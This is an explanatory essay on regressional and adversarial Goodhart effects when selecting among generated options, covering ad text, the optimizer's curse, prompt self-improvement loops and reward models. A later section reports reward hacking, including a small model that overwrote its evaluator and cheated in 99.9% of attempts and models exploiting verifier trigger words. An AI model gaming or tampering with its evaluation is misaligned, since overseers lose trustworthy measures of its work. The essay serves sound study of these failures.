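# Regressional and adversarial Goodhart effects in selecting among generated options

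## Picking the option with the best score

Regressional and adversarial Goodhart effects are two ways the best-scoring option in a large set turns out worse than its score. Both are named after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it. The effects matter whenever someone produces many candidates, scores them all and keeps the top one, as when a laboratory screens molecules or a programmer has a language model write fifty versions of a function and runs the same tests on each. In the regressional case, part of the winner's score comes from chance errors in its favour. In the adversarial case, the person or system that produced the options has found places where the score is wrong.

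Suppose a firm has a language model write 10,000 advertising texts for a product, shows each one to 1,000 people, and keeps the text with the highest click rate. The firm wants lasting sales, meaning purchases that customers don't return. But it can't wait a year to learn which text brings those, so it chooses by click rate.

Meta has built something close to this. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' texts and was trained on the click rates of past ads. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those with AdLlama got click rates 6.7% higher than those with an earlier model trained only to imitate good ads (roughly 3.3% against 3.1%). The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that click rate is a proxy for the true goal, purchases. They used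 clicks because purchases are so rare that their rate is much noisier. They interpret the result as a better return for advertisers, but the trial measured clicks, so this interpretation assumes that the extra people who clicked bought about as often as the rest.

### The gap

Write G for what the chooser wants from an option (the goal, or the option's true quality) and M for the score the chooser can measure (the metric). Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use these letters, and their simplest model is

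M = G + error,

with the error drawn from a normal distribution. Subtracting G from M only makes sense if both are on one scale, so for the firm let G be the click rate that an honest text with the same lasting sales would draw. The gap is then M − G for the option the firm selected. The last few words matter. Errors can average out to zero over all 10,000 texts and still leave a large gap for the winner, because the firm did not pick the winner at random.

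Some of the error in a measured click rate is random, because it depends on who happened to see the text. A text with an underlying click rate of 3% will get about 30 clicks from 1,000 people, with a standard deviation of about 5.4 clicks, so a measured rate of 2.5% or 3.5% is not unusual. Measuring again with a different 1,000 people would give a new random error.

Suppose one of the texts reads "Your parcel is waiting", but the firm sells shoes. People click, find shoes and leave, and the next thousand people click just as often. The error comes from the text itself and recurs every time the firm applies the same metric, so it is a fixed error. A text is an exploit if it scores high because of a fixed error but is worth little by the goal.

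Suppose the winning text had a click rate of 5.2% in the test. The firm then shows it to a million new people and gets 4.6%. A year later, its sales match those of an honest text with a click rate of 3.1%. Of the 2.1 percentage point gap, 0.6 was luck and 1.5 came from the text misleading people. Showing the text to a million more people revealed the luck, but no number of viewers would have revealed the part that came from misleading them.

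A team at Alibaba encountered the regressional effect on a large scale. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a language model write titles for items on a shopping platform and tested them on users against human-written titles. Most items got few views. A model trained on results from items with at most 100 views picked the better of two titles 52.3% of the time, barely better than chance. Training on items with more than 500 views raised this to 57.6%. The team therefore ran a duplicate of the whole experiment alongside the original, with the same titles and the same share of traffic, and gave full weight only to wins that happened in both. This is a sensible way to filter out luck, but it doesn't filter out misleading titles, which would win in both groups.

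The firm could try to remove fixed error by counting purchases instead of clicks. But if 3% of viewers click and 2% of those who click buy, 1,000 viewers yield 0.6 purchases on average, and most of the 10,000 texts would score zero or one. The AdLlama footnote describes this tradeoff, in which a metric closer to the goal can easily be noisier.

Chance errors in the training data can also become fixed errors in the metric. AdLlama learned from clicks indirectly, through a reward model, which is a second model that reads a text and returns a score. Jiang and colleagues trained the reward model on past ads that differed only in their wording. The clicks on those ads were partly luck, and some of it will have gone into the reward model. Once training ends, a reward model of this sort gives the same text the same score every time, so any error in that score is fixed, even if it began as chance.

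### Blind sampling and guided search

So far the firm has generated all its texts before looking at the clicks. This is blind sampling, because no text depends on how an earlier one scored. "Your parcel is waiting" gets into the test only about as often as the language model happens to write it.

The firm could instead work in twenty rounds of 500. After each round it shows the language model the click rates so far and asks for more texts like the best ones. If the parcel text turns up in round three, round four may contain thirty variations on it, one of which may mislead people better than the original did. This is guided search, which includes evolutionary methods, hill climbing (repeatedly changing the current best option and keeping any change that raises the score) and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it produces high-scoring output more often. The firm still generates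 10,000 texts and uses the same metric, but earlier scores now influence which texts get written.

Chen and colleagues tried both in turn. They first had a language model write several titles per item by plain sampling, for a million items over two weeks. The more titles an item had, the more likely it was that at least one beat the human-written title. Luck alone would produce some of that rise, since each extra title is another chance to win by luck. But titles in larger batches were worse on average, with a smaller share beating the human one. The team then added guidance by training a model on 50,000 pairs, each made of a winning title and the human title it had beaten. The trained model won only 42.1% of its comparisons with human titles. The team attributes this to noisy wins, which is plausible given the figures for items with few views. A later version, which generated candidates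 differently and gave less weight to wins that failed to repeat, raised click rates by 1.11% over human-written titles.

AdLlama falls between the firm's two procedures because its search was guided by the reward model but not by real clicks. During training, the model repeatedly wrote a text, received a score from the reward model, and was adjusted in response. The team had to subtract a length penalty to keep the texts from getting too long. There was only one round with respect to real clicks, since the click data came from past ads and nobody fed the clicks on AdLlama's own texts back into its training. Jiang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest an iterative version as a next step.

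### How hard best-of-n pushes

The firm's first procedure is called best-of-n, which means drawing n options by blind sampling and keeping the one with the highest score. Here n = 10,000. Asking how the gap grows "with optimization pressure" requires a measure of how strongly a procedure optimizes the metric. For best-of-n, this can be n, and for guided search it could be the number of steps. The literature on language models often uses a third measure, the distance between what the procedure returns and what the generator would have produced without selection.

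The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the probability that the procedure returns an option with the probability that the generator produces that option in a single draw. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, with each option weighted by its probability of being returned. It is measured in nats, where one nat corresponds to a factor of e (about 2.72) in probability, as one bit corresponds to a factor of 2.

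For best-of-n the distance has a simple formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n.

Suppose everything the generator might write is ranked by score, and let u be a text's position in that ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere. For the best of n draws, its probability density is n·u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first is log n + (n−1)·log u. For the winner, log u averages −1/n, so the log ratio averages log n − (n−1)/n, which is the formula.

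With n = 10,000 that gives 9.21 − 1.00, or about 8.2 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 note on the mathematics of best-of-n, offers a way to picture this figure. If a procedure keeps drawing until it gets an option from some chosen subset, its KL divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's probability. So 8.2 nats is the divergence from drawing until one gets a text from a set that the generator hits about once in 3,700 draws. This rate is higher than once in 10,000 because the best of 10,000 draws is often not in the generator's top ten-thousandth. About 37% of the time, none of the draws lands there.

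The formula gives an upper bound on the distance, although papers had commonly treated it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give a counterexample in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, using a generator with only two possible outputs, equally likely. At most, best-of-n returns the better output every time, which is a distance of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. They also prove that the formula is close when the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws. If no single text has a probability above one in a trillion, the formula is off by at most 0.0002 nats at n = 10,000. Repeats will often be unlikely for long texts, but they may not be for short advertising titles. Chen and colleagues found that ten sampled titles for an item resembled one another more than five did.

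Luck also lowers the true figure. If clicks were pure chance, the winner would be a random text and the distance from the generator would be zero for any n. So 8.2 nats is the most that the firm's selection can have shifted the texts.

The distance grows slowly with n, from 3.6 nats at n = 100 to 5.9 at n = 1,000, and each further factor of ten adds about 2.3. OpenAI reports that in the settings its researchers had studied, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats.

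KL is useful for comparisons within one method, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, advise against using it to compare the two methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and also for the same amount of damage. A model can drift far from where it started in ways unrelated to the score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

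### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone leans on it "for control purposes". The better-known wording dates from the 1990s: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither version explains why this happens. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, proposed that there are at least four different mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant later worked them out in more detail. In the firm's terms:

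- *Regressional*: selecting for a high metric also selects for the difference between metric and goal, so the winning text probably had a lucky audience.
- *Extremal*: at extreme scores the metric and the goal are related differently than at ordinary ones. Among everyday ads more clicks may well mean more sales, while a click rate of 30% probably means a trick.
- *Causal*: the firm raises the metric by a route that bypasses the goal, for instance by placing the ad where people's thumbs hit it by accident.
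- *Adversarial*: an agent with other goals exploits the firm's reliance on the metric, like an agency that is paid per click and writes parcel notices.

The variants of Goodhart's law often occur together. Writers disagree about whether "adversarial" requires an agent that intends to game the metric or only a search that finds the metric's errors.

Garrabrant calls the regressional variant by far the most benign of the four, and also the hardest to avoid. It includes what decision analysts call the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option that looks best to turn out worse than expected. If this is the only effect, the top-scoring text is still the firm's best choice, but the firm expects too much of it.

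The adversarial effect has a worse reputation, largely because of claims that its gap grows faster as optimization pressure rises and that more data does not shrink it. People tend to make these claims together, but they need different explanations. If the gap does grow faster, guidance is the likely reason, because each round of search can build on the errors found in the previous one. A gap that persists with more data comes from fixed error, which does not require guidance. For example, "Your parcel is waiting" can win under blind sampling, and its click rate will stay about the same after another million viewers.

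## Random measurement error and why the winner disappoints

Suppose all 10,000 of the firm's texts had the same underlying click rate of 3%. If the firm showed each text to 1,000 people, the winner would still have a measured rate of a little over 5%, and all of the excess over 3% would be luck.

This is the optimizer's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. In their example, three options are each worth exactly zero, and the estimate of each option's value has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who believes it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options the average disappointment rises to about 2, according to a textbook passage that the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes.

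The curse weakens when the options' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new figures for this case, after a reader noticed an error in the original simulation. If the three true values lie one standard deviation of the error apart, the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average (the original paper reported 0.22). At three standard deviations apart, the average overestimate falls to 0.07.

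Bidders at auctions face a closely related problem, the winner's curse. Each bidder estimates the worth of the same object, and the one with the most optimistic estimate tends to win. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) repeats figures from a review of the subject. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money, as one would expect if the highest of seven estimates is usually further off than the highest of three. In the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids came to $900 million and the second-highest bids to only $370 million. This gap suggests that the companies' estimates differed enormously, though it doesn't prove that the winners overpaid.

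### How much of a winning score is real

Usually the options do differ, and part of a high score is deserved. How large a part depends on how widely true quality varies compared with the error. Take the model M = G + error again, with G and the error independent and both normal, and measure everything from the average so that both have mean zero. If an option scores m and its true quality is g, its error must have been m − g. The probability density of that combination is proportional to

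exp(−g² / 2var(G)) · exp(−(m − g)² / 2var(error)).

As a function of g, this is another normal curve. It peaks where g/var(G) = (m − g)/var(error), and solving for g gives the expected true quality:

E[G | M = m] = m · var(G) / (var(G) + var(error)).

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each score towards the average. Gao and colleagues give the same formula for reward models and show that it also holds approximately when the error isn't normally distributed, as long as it stays within narrow bounds.

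Calculating the gap for best-of-n also requires the winner's score. The highest of n draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54 for n = 10, 2.51 for n = 100 and 3.85 for n = 10,000. The chance that a single draw exceeds z falls roughly as exp(−z²/2), so the highest of n draws should lie near the z for which n · exp(−z²/2) = 1, which is √(2 ln n). This approximation grows at about the right rate but is too high, giving 2.15 for n = 10 and 4.29 for n = 10,000.

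If G and the error both have variance 1, scores have variance 2, so the winner's average score is the figure above times √2. This is about 2.2 at n = 10, 3.5 at n = 100 and 5.4 at n = 10,000. The shrinkage factor is one half, so on average, half of the winner's score is real and the other half is the gap. Increasing the number of options a thousandfold, from 10 to 10,000, makes the gap only about two and a half times as large.

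Measuring each option 16 times and averaging the results cuts the error variance to 1/16. At n = 10,000, the winner then scores about 3.97 and has a true quality of 3.74, so the gap between score and true quality shrinks from 2.7 to 0.23. The winner's true quality also rises, from 2.7 to 3.74, because the selection depends less on lucky errors. Measuring 160,000 options once each would take the same number of measurements, but the winner's true quality would be only about 3.2.

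The formula also explains why Garrabrant called the regressional effect benign. Multiplying every score by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so the top scorer is also the option with the highest expected quality, and no rule based only on the scores can do better. A larger n raises both the winning score and the winner's true quality, which goes from 1.1 to 1.8 to 2.7 in the example. Gao and colleagues use this to check their own data. If regressional Goodhart were the only effect, true quality would keep rising with the reward model's score. In their experiments it rose and then fell, so either the errors violated the assumptions behind the formula or there was another effect.

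The order can change if some options have noisier measurements than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrated this with ten invented boxes of gold coins. One box was accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine were off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of those nine labels was 60, but each of the nine boxes held 45 coins. The firm would have the same problem if it showed some texts to 10,000 people and others to 100, and it would have to shrink the noisier scores more before comparing them. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a more elaborate correction of this kind reduced the bias in evaluations at Meta.

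### When errors have heavy tails

The normal model assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. That's reasonable for clicks, since 1,000 viewers can't produce more than 1,000 of them, but it would be a poor assumption if the firm measured revenue. One viewer in ten million might run a chain of shops and order 5,000 pairs of shoes, and the text that person happened to see would win regardless of its wording.

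A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens when only options scoring above a threshold are kept and the threshold is raised, which is much like best-of-n with a growing n. They proved that if the error is independent of true quality and has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of true quality, the expected quality of the selected options falls back to the average of all options, however high the scores (their Theorem 5). If instead the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and true quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of the selected options grows without limit (Theorem 6).

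The difference comes from how quickly large errors become rare. As a rough calculation, suppose an option has scored 10, and true quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If the error has the same distribution, a quality of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a quality of 0 with an error of 10. If the error's density instead falls as 1/x⁴, an error of 10 is only 16 times rarer than an error of 5, while a quality of 5 is as rare as before. A quality of 0 is then about 17,000 times as likely as a quality of 5.

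El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked through the same model for several pairs of distributions. With normal errors, the correlation between score and quality among the top scorers falls to zero extremely slowly as selection gets stricter. With quality spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law (its tail falls like 1/x to some power), stricter selection first raises the quality of the selected options and then lowers it back towards the average, even though the error is unrelated to quality.

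The outcome depends on whether true quality or error has the heavier tail. If both follow power laws and quality has the heavier tail, the score becomes an excellent guide at the extremes, because an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme option. If the error has the heavier tail, the harm may appear only under very strict selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, where the error was small, it began only when the chooser kept about one option in four million. They also offer a more alarming rule of thumb for power-law errors: even a metric with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal may not be safe for picking out less than the top 14%. The two results differ mostly because the goal in the second case has an upper limit, so quality can't grow as large as the errors.

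To test whether the errors of real metrics are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues used two openly available reward models to score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests and ambiguous in one. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed, since heavy-tailed errors would usually make the scores heavy-tailed too. But according to Kwa and colleagues' theorems, light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality should never make quality fall, and Gao and colleagues had observed it falling. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a reward model's errors are not independent of quality.

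### When errors depend on quality

When measurement error depends on quality, selecting harder can stop improving quality even without heavy tails. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example where true quality is normal with variance 1. Options with a quality between −1 and 1 get a normal error with variance 4, and all others get no error. The metric is unbiased at every level of quality, yet almost every very high score belongs to a mediocre option, because a mediocre option with a large positive error is far more common than an outstanding one. The footnote gives the limiting quality of the selected options as 0. It should be 1, since among the options with error, those near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given score, but quality levels off under either limit.

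Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort the possible outcomes by what happens to true quality as the score threshold rises. In the benign form, the score tells less and less about differences among the top options, but quality still climbs towards its maximum. In the weak form quality stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the strong form it sinks to its minimum. They prove that the normal case remains benign when the error is correlated with quality, as long as true quality varies more than the error does. The shrinkage factor just becomes

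(var(G) + cov) / (var(G) + var(error) + 2cov),

where cov is the covariance of G and the error. The condition matters. With a quality variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5, the factor is −0.25, so a higher score means a worse option. This would describe a metric that overrates bad options by a lot and underrates good ones.

The outcome can be even worse when errors are heavy-tailed and also depend on quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but the expected quality of the selected options goes to minus infinity. Worse options have heavier-tailed errors, so the most extreme scores come from the worst options. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which low quality goes with large errors and a *lighter* tail makes quality fall faster. We therefore can't predict the outcome from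 the heaviness of the tail unless we also know how the errors relate to quality.

Purely random error, such as that from which 1,000 people happened to see an ad, is often close to the benign case, because its tails are thin and it depends little on how good the text is. Dependence is a bigger concern with fixed errors, like the one that favours the parcel text.

### An experiment with self-improving prompts

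Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the curse in systems that rewrite their own instructions. Such a system might start from the instruction "Classify the question." A language model is given the current instruction and four tasks it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The system scores all four on a small set of tasks, the selection set, and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction. It repeats this process, typically for 20 rounds, with the same selection set.

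Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 tasks that were not used in the selection, which gives a good estimate of true accuracy. The tasks were to sort questions into 50 types (the TREC dataset), sort bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solve school maths problems (GSM8K). Most runs used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

The luck here comes mainly from which tasks are in the selection set. An instruction that happens to suit those 16 tasks will suit them again next round, so the error stays the same throughout the loop. Unlike the parcel text's advantage, this error would disappear on a fresh set of tasks, and it shrinks as the selection set grows.

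Hu and Tang adapt the normal model to this situation by splitting the error in two. A candidate's measured improvement over the current instruction is

true improvement + shared error + own error.

The candidates share part of their measurement error because all four are compared with the same current instruction on the same tasks. If that instruction scored well by luck, all four look worse than they are by the same amount. This can't change which candidate wins, so only their individual errors enter the shrinkage formula for the winner's lead over the other candidates. The highest of four standard normal draws averages 1.03, so the approximation √(2 ln 4) = 1.67 would be far too high.

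Adopting a change only when it seems to help is also selection, even with a single candidate. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the measurement error. The loop adopts it only if the error exceeds +1 standard deviation. In those cases the error averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the loop records an average gain of 0.53 standard deviations even though accuracy fell by one.

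This happens often, because most rewrites do harm. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task. Random error can therefore lower true quality in such a loop. This is consistent with the benign picture, because shrinkage pulls a score towards the average candidate, which here is worse than the current instruction. Suppose rewrites lower accuracy by 7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7 points in their true effects and 8 in the measurement error. By the shrinkage formula, a rewrite then has to look about 9 points better than the current instruction before we should expect it to be any improvement.

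The model's predictions were fairly accurate. With 16 selection tasks, the winner's real lead over the average candidate in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead. The normal formula's predictions of this fraction were off by 0.06 on average. Using the actual distribution of effects, which had heavier tails because a few rewrites were disastrous, reduced the average error to 0.03. In separate loops in which selection really used 16 tasks, the measured gain from first-round adoptions exceeded the real gain by 9.1 points on average. The model predicted 9.0, but errors of several points in individual settings cancelled out in that average.

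Later adoptions overstated the gain by only 5.2 points, whereas the model predicts 9.7. Hu and Tang suspect the cause is what they call lock-in. An instruction adopted partly through luck is hard to beat, so its successors face a stricter threshold. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it.

Hu and Tang wrote down five hypotheses for the main study before starting 336 runs. The clearest result was that using more selection tasks narrowed the gap between a loop's final score on its selection set and its accuracy on the held-out tasks, from 13–20 points with 16 tasks to 1–5 points with 256. The drop was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance in the fourth (p = 0.058). Sixteen times as many tasks make the measurement error four times smaller, and the gap shrank by a factor of between 4 and 13. This fits the shrinkage formula, because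 with less error, selection also depends more on real differences between candidates.

The other hypotheses did worse:

- Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce better instructions. On TREC they did, with gains in true accuracy rising from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. On GSM8K there was no detectable difference.
- In exploratory runs on Banking77 with 16 tasks, the loop had ended 5.4 points worse than it began. In the main study the loss was 0.6 points, indistinguishable from zero, while the loop's own score rose by 12.5.
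- A stricter rule for adopting changes, which applied shrinkage with figures from a pilot run, ended 2.1 points *below* the plain rule of keeping whatever scores better.
- Choosing a candidate on half of the selection tasks and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below the plain rule. Neither of these last two differences was significant overall.

The plain rule did not leave a loop clearly worse than it began in any of the four main settings, but the reported gains could be too high. When Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that was already good, the reported gains from loops with 16 tasks were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, while true accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

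They found the same thing in two published tools for optimizing prompts. GEPA evolves an instruction over many rounds and returns the version with the best score on a validation set, which serves as the selection set. MIPROv2 generates a fixed pool of instructions at the start and searches among them. The table compares the gain implied by each tool's validation score with the gain on held-out tasks, in percentage points.

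| Tool and dataset | Validation tasks | Implied gain | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

GEPA's real gains were no larger with 256 validation tasks than with 16. Its runs had the same total budget of evaluations, so the small set let it build up a pool of 91 candidates instead of 9, and the extra search seems to have made up for the extra noise. (These figures are about the scores the tool uses internally. GEPA's developers report results on separate test sets.)

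With 16 tasks, MIPROv2's overstatement was somewhat smaller than the selection model predicts, while GEPA's was 1.1 to 1.4 times the prediction in shorter runs and 1.5 to 1.9 times in longer ones. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA's pool is itself a product of selection on the validation set. The larger overstatement would fit a guided search that builds on earlier candidates that scored well partly by luck, but two tools and a few small datasets are weak evidence for this.

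A loop can estimate its own progress without bias using relatively few extra evaluations. Hu and Tang scored the first and the current instruction on 64 audit tasks that the loop had never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection tasks uses to score candidates. The gains the loops reported had been 10.8 points too high on average, and the audit removed that bias. A single audit was still typically off by 5.7 points, about as much as the average true gain of 6.2, and measuring a gain of a few points precisely would take a few hundred tasks. Hu and Tang tested only instructions for short tasks with clear right answers, not coding or agents.

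The audit works because nobody selected on those tasks and a right answer there means the same as a right answer anywhere else. New data of the same kind won't help if the metric is wrong. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes a case where the curse persists even when separate parts of the data are used for choosing and checking. The model that predicts each option's value is accurate on average but wrong where data are sparse, and the option that looks best lies in that region.

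## What makes a Goodhart effect adversarial

An agency that writes ads for the firm might well try to game the click rate, because it can learn what the firm measures and may want something other than lasting sales. Nobody in Hu and Tang's experiments was trying to game the selection set.

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant uses "adversarial" only for cases where someone selects options by a metric and a second agent, who knows the metric and has a different goal, makes options that serve that goal score well. The two goals compete for the same resources, so the chooser loses what the agent gains. Garrabrant's shortest example is a would-be professional basketball player who lies about his height.

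An agent can undermine a metric by corrupting only its highest values. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, an earlier version of the taxonomy, describes a hypothetical company that rewards programmers for lines of code. One employee would rather do nothing, so he writes a script that produces useless lines. Line counts may still track real work among the other programmers, and fail only at the very top, where the company looks for people to reward.

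### How an agent can hijack the selection

Manheim and Garrabrant turn this into a small model. The chooser, whom they call the regulator, has a goal and a metric with an error X. The agent has its own goal, and picks its own metric after seeing the regulator's:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A · X

The agent then favours options with a high M_A. For the simplest version of the product, suppose the agency also works for a delivery company and gains when an ad mentions parcels. Let G_A be +1 for texts that mention parcels and −1 for the rest. Let X be +1 for texts that draw more clicks than they deserve and −1 for texts that draw fewer. If the four combinations are equally common, half of the overrated texts mention parcels.

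The agency sends the firm only overrated texts that mention parcels and underrated texts that don't. The firm picks by click rate, so it tends to pick an overrated text, and all the overrated texts it received mention parcels. The agency influenced the choice only by selecting which texts to send, with the underrated ones as filler, and never changed the click counts.

Manheim and Garrabrant add that M_A can be useless as a guide to the agent's own goal until the firm selects among the options. They say that G_A and M_A are uncorrelated over all options if X is normally distributed, but this also requires X to have a mean of zero. If G_A and X are independent, the covariance of G_A and G_A · X is the mean of X times the variance of G_A. Once the firm keeps only options with a high M_R, X has a positive mean among those options, and the correlation between G_A and M_A becomes positive.

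An agency that the firm pays per click is a slightly different case, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The payment changes the agency's goal from G_A to G_A + M_R. If the agency cares only about the payment, its goal is just M_R, and it maximises the firm's metric as a hill-climbing program with no goals of its own would.

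### Search with nobody behind it

Many writers use "adversarial" in a wider sense, for any search that finds and uses the metric's errors. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on a term coined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the case with a wish-granting genie. The genie looks for outcomes that score extremely high by the wish as worded, and the wording is unusually likely to be wrong about those outcomes. This happens even if the genie isn't evil and doesn't know what the wisher meant.

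*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a learning system as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function", which is static and can't respond to attempts to game it. In one of the paper's examples, an evolutionary program that had to design a circuit to keep time instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer. I doubt anyone would say that program had a goal opposed to its designers'.

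The mathematics doesn't need an agent either. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier checks each answer and returns 1 or 0. They assumed a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of those that are wrong. Training raises p and is indifferent to q. The share of correct answers is p(1 − q), so it falls whenever

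p · (rate at which q rises) > (1 − q) · (rate at which p rises).

If p rises from 60% to 80% while q rises from 10% to 40%, the reward rises by a third, but the share of correct answers falls from 54% to 48%. Nothing in the model has a goal or knows what the verifier checks.

On the strict view, most of this is extremal or causal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues took that view of their own experiments, in which true quality rose and then fell as the reward model's score went up. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. For instance, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length long after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues set aside adversarial Goodhart because their 2022 models were too weak to carry out an adversarial strategy.

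The strict label can depend on who acts rather than on what happens. Manheim and Garrabrant list a teacher who changes test scores as a causal effect, but only if the teacher set the metric. If the teacher works for the person who set it, the same act belongs in a different category.

It has also become harder to say which systems are agents. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which a small language model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated it. The model ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. This surely fits Gao and colleagues' definition of the adversarial variant, in which the model "actively manipulates the proxy". But ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to explain the cheating, since attempts that tampered with the evaluator earned rewards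 and so became more common. The scores would have been just as worthless whether or not Phi-4-mini had a goal of its own, which is hard to determine.

### Two questions in place of one

It is easier to tell whether the metric's error is random or fixed, and whether earlier scores guide the generator.

When the generator is blind to the error and the error is random, the result is the optimizer's curse. If the error is fixed instead, "Your parcel is waiting" can win, but only if the language model happens to write it, so the outcome depends on how often the model writes such texts.

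Guided search with random error is the least familiar combination. Suppose the firm improves its ads over twenty rounds and recruits new viewers each time. An ad that did well by luck in round three will inspire variations in round four, but the luck doesn't pass to them, so the search can't build on the error from round to round. The firm still wastes effort and may record inflated scores along the way.

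Experiments with RLVR support this, within limits. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts some share of wrong answers and wrongly rejects some share of right ones, regardless of the answers' content. The average reward for a right answer then exceeds that for a wrong one by 1 minus the sum of the two shares. As long as this difference is positive, training should push in the right direction, only more slowly. Gupta and Joshi report a study that flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves a difference of 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were flipped, so the theory doesn't always hold.

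A guided search can learn to exploit an error that stays the same. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and introduced controlled errors into the verifier. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but its accuracy levelled off at 64%. When the word was "python", the model learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 86% for a model trained with a sound verifier.

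*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) similarly compares seven damaged verifiers, also scoring every output with an exact verifier, and describes the effect of noise as dilution.

Guidance and a fixed error make exploitation possible, but the error does no special harm unless the search can reach it and reproduce it. Egashira's team tried a trigger word that worked only half the time, and according to Gupta and Joshi the model didn't exploit it. The survey also covers a study of programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. These false passes inflated the training reward, but they didn't become more common over 800 steps of training and didn't change accuracy on other tests.

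The agency is a fifth case. Its error is fixed, like the parcel text's, but the agency acts on knowledge of the metric and a goal of its own, and it may never need to see a score.

### A worthless option among a thousand good ones

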